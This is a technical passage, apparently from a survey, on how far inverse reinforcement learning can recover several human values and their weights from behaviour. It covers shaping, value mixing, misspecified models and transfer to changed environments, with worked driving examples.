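### Shaping and rescaling several values

With several values, each one can have its own potential $\Phi_i$. An agent with weights $\mathbf{w}$ then receives

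$$\sum_i w_i\left(R_i + \gamma\,\Phi_i(s') - \Phi_i(s)\right) = \sum_i w_i R_i + \gamma\,\Phi_{\mathbf{w}}(s') - \Phi_{\mathbf{w}}(s), \qquad \Phi_{\mathbf{w}} = \sum_i w_i \Phi_i.$$

The added part is an ordinary shaping term, so it leaves the agent's best policy unchanged whatever the weights, although the combined potential differs between agents.

Mannion and colleagues prove that shaping also leaves the same policies on the Pareto front. Shaping lowers every policy's expected return on objective $i$ by the same amount, $\Phi_i(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. If runs stop after a fixed number of steps, the final potential must be zero; otherwise, the returns of policies that end in different states would shift by different amounts.

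They tested this with a simulated submarine that looks for treasure and tries to save time. They trained it with 100 sets of weights, using helpful shaping, misleading shaping or none. In one version of the game, weighted sums can reach all ten policies on the front, and training produced all ten under all three conditions. In another version, training produced the same two policies under all three conditions. Misleading shaping only slowed learning.

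An agent that doesn't use a weighted sum may change its choice, however. For example, an agent that judges each policy by its worse value picks (4, 4) from policies with returns (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). A potential of −8 for the first value at the start adds 8 to each policy's first return, giving (18, 0), (8, 10) and (12, 4). The agent now picks the second policy, whose worse value of 8 is the highest of the three.

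Rescaling a single value can change what even a linear agent chooses. In the earlier example, the driver switched from the highway to the city when fuel was measured in a larger unit.

### Different values that explain the same behaviour

If a program has to learn the grounding and the weights from behaviour alone, it can also mix the values together. Let $M$ be any invertible matrix. Replace the reward vector $\mathbf{R}$ by $M\mathbf{R}$ and the weights $\mathbf{w}$ by $M^{-\top}\mathbf{w}$, the inverse transpose of $M$ times $\mathbf{w}$. The total reward is then

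$$\left(M^{-\top}\mathbf{w}\right)^{\top} M\mathbf{R} = \mathbf{w}^{\top}M^{-1}M\mathbf{R} = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{R}.$$

Unlike shaping, mixing leaves the agent's total reward at every step unchanged. The agent therefore behaves as before, including every mistake, and even a program given the exact total couldn't detect the mixing.

For example, let $R_1$ be efficiency and $R_2$ sustainability, and suppose the program learns $R' = (R_1 + 0.5R_2,\ R_2)$. Then

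$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M^{-\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

and equal weights of (0.5, 0.5) become (0.5, 0.25). The driver cares equally about both values but now seems to care twice as much about efficiency. What the program calls efficiency already contains half of the fuel consumption, so sustainability needs less weight of its own.

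The city route and the highway look like this under both descriptions.

| | True values | Total at (0.5, 0.5) | Mixed values | Total at (0.5, 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | (−1.8, −2.0) | −1.90 | (−2.8, −2.0) | −1.90 |
| Highway | (−2.1, −1.2) | −1.65 | (−2.7, −1.2) | −1.65 |

The mixed version gives the same totals, but it removes the conflict between the values. It makes the highway better on both values, when in fact the city route is more efficient. A program that used the mixed version to explain the driver's choice would wrongly report that the driver gave up nothing by taking the highway.

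Requiring the weights to sum to one doesn't remove this ambiguity. Dividing the mixed efficiency by 1.5 raises its weight from 0.5 to 0.75, and the weights (0.75, 0.25) then sum to one.

### Do separate labels or more agents help?

Experts who judge one value at a time can reveal the mixture, because they say the city route is more efficient while the mixed reward ranks the highway first. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' weights can refer to named values only because they collect labels for each value separately.

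More detailed labels rule out more mixing. Suppose the program adds $\epsilon$ times sustainability to efficiency. The city's advantage on "efficiency" is then $0.3 - 0.8\,\epsilon$, so an error-free yes-or-no label rules out only values of $\epsilon$ above 0.375. At $\epsilon = 0.3$, the label would still be correct, but an agent that weights both values equally would be assigned weights of (0.5, 0.35). A pair of routes closer in efficiency would lower the limit. A graded label exposes mixing much sooner, because at $\epsilon = 0.3$ the correct label for this pair is 0.57 and the mixed reward predicts 0.51.

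Enough exact graded labels rule out mixing. Enough varied yes-or-no labels can also rule it out, but they leave the scale between values uncertain. Both kinds of label depend on experts who can judge one value while setting aside everything else they care about. If an expert tends to call a route efficient because it burns little fuel, the labels already contain the mixture.

Observing more agents doesn't solve the problem, because the program can apply the same matrix to everybody's weights. Eldagla and colleagues made this point about comparisons, and it also applies to behaviour. For example, the routes of a few drivers with different priorities may show that all their rewards are combinations of two underlying ones, but they don't show which two combinations are efficiency and sustainability.

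Because weights can't be negative, observing an unusual agent can rule out some mixtures. In the example, weights of $(w_1, w_2)$ become $(w_1,\ w_2 - 0.5w_1)$. A driver with weights of (0.8, 0.2) would end up with −0.2 on sustainability, so observing this driver rules the mixture out. But the program could also subtract half of sustainability from efficiency. The weights then become $(w_1,\ w_2 + 0.5w_1)$, which are never negative, so observing a driver can't rule out this second mixture.

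The values would be determined, except for their names and scales, if for each value at least one agent cared about nothing else and the program required the same of the values it learns. The program would then have to use those agents' total rewards as the values. The road simulation happens to include such drivers, but they are probably rare among real people, and the program could not check whether they exist.

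*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) pools data from many tasks by assuming that the agents' log choice probabilities are combinations of a few shared components. This is a sensible way to get more out of limited data, but the components are subject to the same mixing, so they needn't correspond to values a person could name.

Observing agents who differ in their discount factors, rather than their weights, can remove the ambiguity caused by shaping terms. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) describes a result by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch about two agents who share a reward but discount the future differently. If the observer knows both discount factors and the environment meets a technical condition, the agents' policies determine the reward up to a constant. A shaping term that cancels at one discount factor usually doesn't cancel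 at the other. The ambiguity from mixing values remains, because mixing never changes the total reward.

If judges can also answer "incomparable", as in Drago and colleagues' model, fewer matrices fit their answers. With two values, the only remaining ambiguity may be that the values can be swapped. To narrow the matrices this far with $k$ features, the program needs comparisons with at least $k(k+1)/2$ distinct feature differences. For the 22 road features that Ziebart and colleagues used, that is 253 differences.

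### Preferences and biases

These results all assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its reward into behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It calls the step from reward to behaviour the planner, which includes all of a person's skills and biases. An observer who sees only the behaviour has to infer both the planner and the reward.

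A driver who always takes the highway could then fit any of these descriptions.

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Chooses the best route | Saves time and fuel |
| Chooses the worst route | Wastes time and fuel |
| Takes the highway whatever the reward is | Zero for everything |
| Chooses the highest immediate reward | 1 for each turn the driver takes, 0 for any other |

For any policy and any reward, some planner would produce that policy from that reward. Watching the driver in more environments won't identify the reward, because each pair of planner and reward can be extended to fit whatever the driver does there.

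When several explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. They argue that the last two descriptions in the table are close to the simplest possible, because any correct description lets one calculate the driver's behaviour, and a few more lines of code turn that behaviour into either of them. The second description differs from the first by only two minus signs, one for the planner and one for the reward, so both are about equally simple.

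They also argue that a realistic description of a person is longer than the degenerate ones. It would have to state, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This is a conjecture supported by a qualitative argument, and the argument about the reversed reward doesn't depend on it.

Armstrong and Mindermann still hope the task can be done. People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a few will be enough for a program to make such judgements too.

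Value system learning already makes several assumptions that narrow down what a driver might value. Once the experts' labels have fixed the grounding, the rule against negative weights excludes a driver who wants to waste time and fuel, and the requirement that weights sum to one excludes a driver who cares about none of the values. The method also assumes that experts label honestly and reasonably well. But these assumptions don't distinguish a driver's weights from their biases. A driver who takes the highway may care about fuel, or may care only about time and overestimate the traffic in the city.

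*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) summarises how other researchers have tried to make progress. Some build known biases into their models of human behaviour, such as the tendency to discount the near future more steeply than the distant future. Chan and colleagues tested many models from psychology and found that a wrong model can cause large errors in the learned reward, but that the errors shrink as the model improves. Rohin Shah and colleagues learned the planner and the reward in two steps, and reported significant practical difficulties. These researchers accept that a program needs assumptions about people, and try to find good ones.

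### Slightly wrong models of the agent

Models of people are never exactly right, so it matters how wrong they can be. In their 2022 paper, Skalse and Abate studied a learner with unlimited data and the wrong model. A learner that assumes perfect choices has no guarantee if that assumption is even slightly wrong. A learner that assumes Boltzmann-rational choices still learns a reward with the right optimal policy if the agent takes every action at least sometimes and the best ones most often, even if the agent is more careless at some junctions than at others. This guarantee assumes that the learner can choose any reward. With only two or three weights, it may find none that fits.

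The Boltzmann-rational and causal-entropy models guarantee the right ranking of all policies only if they contain no error other than a wrong noise level that is the same everywhere.

For the driver who took the highway on 66 per cent of trips, a wrong noise level moved the weight on efficiency from 0.67 to 0.12 because the weights had to sum to one. Suppose the weights can instead have any size, and the noise level is wrongly assumed to be 1 instead of 0.1. Fitting the same driver's choices at both forks, 66 per cent for the highway and 34 per cent for the slow road, then gives weights of about (6.6, 3.3), and dividing by their sum gives the correct (0.67, 0.33). A program should therefore fit the weights first and normalise them afterwards. Cherukuri and Lala measure the error of learned weights by an angle, which also ignores their overall size.

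No such remedy exists for a wrong discount factor. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a nearly correct discount factor need not give a nearly correct ranking of policies. In 2022, they had expected that it presumably would. They use a distance between rewards that runs from 0, when two rewards rank all policies identically, to 1. However small the error in the discount factor, the distance between the learned and the true reward can reach 0.5, which means the two are almost unrelated.

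Shaping explains why. Adding $K(0.99\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s))$ to any reward makes no difference to an agent with a discount factor of 0.99, however large $K$ is. For an agent with a discount factor of 0.98, it acts like an extra reward of $0.01K\,\Phi(s')$ for entering state $s'$. If $K$ is 1,000 and a state has a potential of 1, the bonus for entering it is 10. The bonus shrinks as the two discount factors get closer, but a larger $K$ can offset this.

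Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for a slightly wrong model of the transitions, and another for small errors in the observed policy. If one driver takes the highway on 51 per cent of trips and another on 49 per cent, they behave almost identically but prefer opposite routes. An observer would need about 2,500 trips from each to tell them apart with any confidence.

These are worst cases over all possible rewards, and Skalse and Abate note that restricting the rewards may avoid some of them. A fixed grounding with three values restricts them severely and usually leaves no way to add an enormous shaping term. The inferred weights can still be quite wrong. If an agent with a discount factor of 0.95 is indifferent between one unit of comfort now and one unit of sustainability 20 steps later, comfort has 26 per cent of their combined weight. An observer who assumes a discount factor of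 0.99 will calculate 45 per cent, because they attribute some of the agent's impatience to a preference for comfort. Published estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary widely, so an error of this size is plausible.

Using several agents can't fully protect against wrong assumptions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* shows that if the assumed discount factors are wrong, the set of rewards that fit may not include the true one. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers two experts with the same reward in different environments. In principle, their behaviour determines the reward up to a constant if the environments differ in the right way. But the paper constructs a case in which both experts are also nearly optimal for the negative of their reward, so a learner that accepts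 a nearly perfect fit could infer a reward with the wrong sign.

### When the ambiguity is harmless

Whether this matters depends on how the learned values will be used. In the table, "refitted" means that the program learns the weights again after the grounding changes.

| Intended use | Separate shaping of each value | One factor for all values | A different factor for each value | Mixing the values |
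|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce an agent's best behaviour in the same environment | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless if refitted | Harmless if refitted |
| Act on new weights, for example from a questionnaire | Harmless | Harmless | Harmful | Harmful |
| Compare the ratio of two weights between agents | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless if refitted | Harmful |
| Show which step was bad for a value | Harmful | Harmless | Harmless | Harmful |

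Skalse and colleagues conclude that most kinds of data are enough to find the best policy in the environment the data came from. The main exception is error-free comparisons when outcomes are random, because a ranking alone doesn't determine which risks are worth taking. Ranking the second-best options requires more information. A driver's error-free routes can't fully determine that ranking, but a noisy driver's choice frequencies can if the model of the noise is correct. Even shaping can be harmful if the environment changes, because the potentials may no longer cancel.

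A comfort reward learned from whole trips may rank every route correctly but still attribute a rough stretch to the wrong road, so using it to explain single steps takes more care than using it to choose a route. Anyone who wants to tell a driver which road to avoid, or a city which road to repair, should also ask people to judge short stretches.

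## Using learned values in a changed environment

Shaping can shift discomfort from one road to the next without changing any driver's choice, as long as the roads stay the same. But cities close roads and widen motorways, new drivers sign up, and companies move software between cities. Whether a learned value system still works depends on what has changed.

| What is new | Example | Tested on value systems? |
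|---|---|---|
| The trajectories | The program ranks two routes that no expert compared | Yes |
| The agent | A driver with other priorities uses the same grounding | Yes, with simulated agents |
| The dynamics (the transition function) | A road closes, or jams become rarer | No |
| The meaning of the features | In the new city, main roads are quiet and smooth | No |

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested their groundings on random pairs of trajectories and used each grounding for a series of agents with different weights. They did much the same for groups in their work on societies. But the agents always stayed in the building or on the road network where the program had learned. The closest thing to a test in a new environment comes from Google Maps, where a reward learned in one region predicted routes less well in others. However, that reward was not divided into separate values, and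 the regions differ in their drivers as well as their roads.

### A small change in traffic

Skalse and Abate prove that values learned from behaviour in one environment can't guarantee good decisions in another. For example, a driver takes either the motorway or a back road to work each morning and ends up in one of two states, "on time" or "late". The options are the same whatever happened the day before. The back road always makes the driver late and earns −1. The motorway is clear half the time, which gets the driver there on time and earns 0. Otherwise a jam makes the driver late and earns −4. The motorway averages −2, so the back road is better.

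An observer who sees only the driver's choices can't detect redistribution, so any pair of motorway rewards with an average of −2 fits those choices equally well. When the traffic changes, the pairs no longer all have the same average, so they can predict different choices.

| Motorway rewards (clear, jam) | Average if clear 50% of the time | Clear 51% | Clear 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −4) | −2.00 | −1.96 | −0.40 |
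| (−4, 0) | −2.00 | −2.04 | −3.60 |
| (1,000, −1,004) | −2.00 | 18.04 | 799.60 |

If a new lane keeps the motorway clear 90 per cent of the time, the driver should switch to the motorway under the true rewards but stay on the back road under the reversed ones. With the extreme rewards in the last row, a change of one percentage point is enough to reverse the decision.

Skalse and Abate consider data that redistribution leaves unchanged. They prove that after any change to the dynamics, even in a single state, some rewards that fit such data are as different from each other as two rewards can be. This holds for error-free behaviour and for both standard models of noisy behaviour. A similar theorem, based on shaping, covers changes to the discount factor.

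The paper's example is a robot on a slippery grid. When it tries to move right, it lands to the right, above right or below right with equal probability. A reward of 1 for every landing averages 1, and so does a reward of −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for landing on either diagonal. On a dry floor, where the robot always lands directly to the right, moving right earns 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second.

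A known limit on the size of the rewards helps if the change is small. If the designers know that no trip can have a reward above 4 or below −4, the motorway's average at 51 per cent must lie between −2.04 and −1.96, so the back road is still the better choice. At 90 per cent, the average could be anything from −3.6 to −0.4, which is too wide a range to show which road is better.

Redistribution can't occur in Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' model, but a related problem can, because its rewards can become outdated. The model would give the motorway a single reward of −2, an average that already includes the old traffic. After the city adds the lane, the correct reward is −0.4, but the program will still use −2.

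In the firefighter simulation, any action that leaves the firefighter incapacitated earns −1 on both professionalism and proximity. Attacking a severe fire aggressively has this result for a moderately injured firefighter without equipment ready. If better protective clothing prevented the injury, the same action should earn 0.3 on professionalism and 0.5 on proximity. The learned network would still return about −1 for both, because its inputs are the situation and the action, and neither has changed.

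It therefore seems safer to attach rewards to results, such as being stuck or getting hurt, wherever experts can judge them. An expert who compares an on-time motorway trip with one delayed by traffic shows directly which is worse. But these comparisons give no information about steps that were impossible in the old environment, such as driving on a road that had not been built.

### Two experts in different environments

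Observing behavior driven by the same priorities in a second environment can reveal some of what the first does not show about them. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) considers two experts who share a reward but face different dynamics or have different discount factors. The reward depends on the state and the action, and the observer knows both policies exactly, including how noisy they are.

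Either expert alone leaves one number per state undetermined. A change to the reward escapes both of them only if it amounts to shaping in both environments, which means that there are functions $v_1$ and $v_2$ such that

$$v_1(s) - \gamma_1\,\mathbb{E}_1\left[v_1(s')\right] = v_2(s) - \gamma_2\,\mathbb{E}_2\left[v_2(s')\right]$$

for every state and action. Here $\mathbb{E}_1$ and $\mathbb{E}_2$ are averages over the next state in the two environments. Constant functions can always satisfy this equation. If nothing else does, the two experts together determine the reward up to an added constant.

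Rolland and colleagues reduce this to a condition on a matrix built from the two transition functions and discount factors. The matrix has two columns per state, and its rank (the number of independent columns) must be one less than the number of columns. In an environment with 400 states, for example, the rank would have to be 799. The condition is necessary and sufficient, and if designers know the dynamics, they can check it before recording any behaviour.

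The leftover constant is harmless if all runs have the same length. But on a trip that ends at the destination, an extra reward of 0.1 per road segment would favour routes with many short segments. The designers would have to fix the constant some other way, for example by setting the reward for being parked to zero.

The condition held in all 100 randomly generated environments that Rolland and colleagues tried, and in a 100-cell grid where the experts made unintended moves at two different rates. It always fails when the state includes something that changes independently of the agent's actions, such as the weather. A driver may prefer sunny days to rainy ones, but observing any number of experts, even in different cities, could not reveal this because driving does not affect the weather.

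For the same reason, not knowing how much the driver enjoys the sun rarely matters. Rolland and colleagues give a milder condition under which a learned reward can be used in one particular new environment, which is that observing an expert there would reveal nothing more about the reward. In a grid with changing wind, four experts were enough to predict behaviour under any other distribution of wind directions, even though their rewards remained partly undetermined. In a model of a firm's investments, the matrix had rank 552 rather than the required 799, but the learned reward still gave the right policy in a third environment.

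### Nearly identical environments

Real observers see a limited number of choices, so they can only find a reward for which both experts are approximately optimal. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that relying on such a reward can give very poor results even when the rank condition holds. Their example has two states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. The agent earns 1 for each step in the good state and 0 in the bad one.

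- In the first environment, the next state is bad 75 per cent of the time, whatever the agent does.
- In the second, it is bad 25 per cent of the time, except that one action in the bad state raises this by a small amount $\beta$.
- In the new environment, that same action keeps the agent in the bad state. The other action leads to the good state, which the agent then never leaves.

The first expert's actions make no difference, so it takes both equally often. The second expert has only a slight reason to avoid the harmful action. If $\beta$ is 5 percentage points, it takes that action about 48.9 per cent of the time. An agent with the opposite reward, which loses 1 for each step in the good state, would take it about 51.1 per cent of the time. An observer would need roughly 2,000 observations of this choice to tell that agent from the second expert with any confidence.

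Suppose the observer picks the opposite reward. In the new environment, an agent trained on it chooses to remain in the bad state 96 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for an agent with the true reward. Its average score falls from about 16.2 to 11.4, counting the bonus for varied behaviour that this model includes. (The paper's definition of the new environment refers to the good state where it should refer to the bad one. As printed, it would give a loss of about 1.1, whereas the reported 4.81 matches the version described here.)

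A reward in this example consists of four numbers, one for each state-action pair, so it is a point in four-dimensional space. For each of the two experts, the reward changes that the expert can't reveal form a plane in that space. Both planes contain the line of constant rewards, and the rank condition requires only that they share nothing else. If the planes are almost parallel, a reward can fit both experts nearly perfectly and still be far from the true one.

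Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure the angle between the planes. In general this is the second principal angle, $\theta_2$, since the first is always zero because of the shared line. If the learned reward makes both experts optimal to within $\hat{\varepsilon}$, then an agent trained on it in any new environment loses at most

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat{\varepsilon}}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)},$$

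where $\eta$ and $\sigma$ depend on the noise model, the discount factor and the size of the rewards. With $\beta$ at 5 percentage points, the angle is about 1.9 degrees. At 75 points, the largest possible value, it is about 36 degrees, which makes the sine term roughly 350 times as large.

Under the usual noise model, the other constants make the bound grow exponentially with how far ahead the agent plans. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that these constants are worst cases and that they don't know how much the constants could be improved.

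An experiment tested the idea in a grid where wind sometimes pushed the agent an extra step. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind, and the program received between a thousand and a million demonstrations from each. Stronger wind increased the angle and made the learned reward work better under a south wind or with the controls switched around.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that a reward learned from a single expert transfers to sufficiently similar environments. They limit the size of the rewards, as in the motorway example at 51 per cent, so their result doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate.

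### Choosing where to watch

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the observer choose the environments in which the agent acts. They attach rewards to states and assume that the agent makes no errors. Experiments can then determine the reward except for its units and an added constant. Behaviour can never reveal these, but they regard this as a harmless matter of representation.

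If the observer can create any dynamics at all, a search in two stages is enough.

1. Find the best and the worst state. The observer pairs up the states and lets the agent stay in one or move to the other. Each experiment tests many pairs at once and halves the number of candidates.
2. Place every other state on the scale between them. In each state, the agent can either stay or accept a gamble between the best and the worst state. If it gambles, the next experiment offers worse odds, and if it stays, better ones.

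For 400 states and a precision of 0.01, this takes about 25 experiments, because the number of experiments grows only logarithmically with the number of states and the precision.

Nobody can rearrange a city like this, so Amin and Singh also consider a fixed list of environments. Their algorithm picks the one that would eliminate the most candidate rewards even if the agent's behaviour there were as uninformative as possible. It needs $n$ times a logarithmic factor experiments to come close to what the best strategy could guarantee with $n$. In simulated 10 × 10 mazes with rewards of up to 10, its largest error was 0.27 after 25 mazes, compared with 0.97 for the better of two random selections. The best result from a single maze was an error above 5.

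Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, drop the assumption of error-free behaviour and work with individual demonstrations. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the noise level is known. Their program first requests demonstrations in each available environment in turn until its estimate of the weights is reliable. It then calculates how much the expert's behaviour in each environment would change if the weights changed, and requests a demonstration in the environment where it would add the most information to what has already been collected.

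After the first phase, the loss in the worst available environment shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate depends on how many independent combinations of feature weights the environments can reveal. The number of environments affects only the length of the first phase. In an environment outside the available ones, some error may remain however many demonstrations are added, because it concerns combinations that none of the available environments reveal.

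In one experiment, the program chose among ten random environments with 20 states each. Villin and colleagues then used 1,000 unseen environments to test what it had learned from 100 demonstrations. The table gives the largest loss, multiplied by 100, when the environments it chose from differed from each other by similar amounts and when some were much more alike than others.

| Method | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
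|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a first phase | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier active method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Actions copied from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Active choice helped most when the list contained many near-duplicates. Skipping the first phase gave slightly better results, even though the proof requires that phase. The last two rows show that a reward learned from demonstrations in only one environment transferred worse than copied behaviour, although researchers often justify inverse reinforcement learning by saying that a learned reward transfers better.

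In a second experiment with 100 mazes, active choice from the start needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as taking turns did with 100. It often selected mazes in which the agent couldn't reach any goal. These mazes were informative because the expert wandered at random in them, which showed that all the places it could reach were equally good.

Often the observer has only one environment and knows where the reward will be used. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives guarantees for this case. According to Villin and colleagues, the guarantees hold only if the original data cover the situations the agent will meet in the new environment.

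### From one reward to several values

None of this work on changed dynamics deals with value systems, but much of it applies if the value rewards serve as the known features, leaving only a few weights to learn. In their example of a firm, Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, remaining capital and investment). Data from two experts then determined the reward exactly, without even an unknown constant.

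A changed environment can also reveal more about a driver. The error-free driver who always takes the highway over the city route has a weight on efficiency below 0.727. Suppose there is also a back road that scores (−2.4, −1.5) on efficiency and sustainability, which is worse than the highway on both, so nobody uses it. When roadworks close the highway, the program can't predict the detour, because the back road and the city route tie at a weight of 0.455 and the driver's weight could be on either side of that. But a single trip during the roadworks shows whether the weight is above or below 0.455. A planner who could choose which roads to close could keep halving the range of possible weights, much as Amin and Singh do.

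An error in the grounding affects every agent who cares about that value, and it can stay hidden until the environment changes. Suppose the program scores the highway at −1.6 on sustainability when the true figure is −1.2. It uses each driver's choices between the highway and the city route to fit weights that sum to one, with the correct noise level of 0.1. The fitted weights compensate for the error, so the program reproduces how often each driver takes the highway. Then the city opens a slow road that saves 0.4 in fuel and loses 0.3 in time compared with the city route, and the program has the correct figures for it.

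| True weight on efficiency | Learned weight | Actually takes the slow road | Predicted to take it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.21 | 62% | 92% |
| 0.67 | 0.48 | 34% | 66% |
| 0.90 | 0.84 | 9% | 13% |

The program overestimates how much all three drivers care about sustainability. Because the drivers share the same grounding, correcting one figure and fitting the weights again fixes the predictions for everyone.

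A grounding learned correctly in one city can be wrong in another. The Shanghai simulation assumes that primary roads are the least comfortable, so a comfort function that relied on road type would score them too low in a city where they are quiet and smooth. More observations of drivers in Shanghai wouldn't correct this, and experts would have to compare routes in the new city.

The units may change even if every feature keeps its meaning. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues divide each cost by the highest total for any path, so a new map whose highest fuel total is twice as large would halve every sustainability score. The driver with weights (2, 1) would then appear to switch from the highway to the city route, as with the larger fuel unit. Anyone who reuses the weights should therefore keep the old map's divisors.
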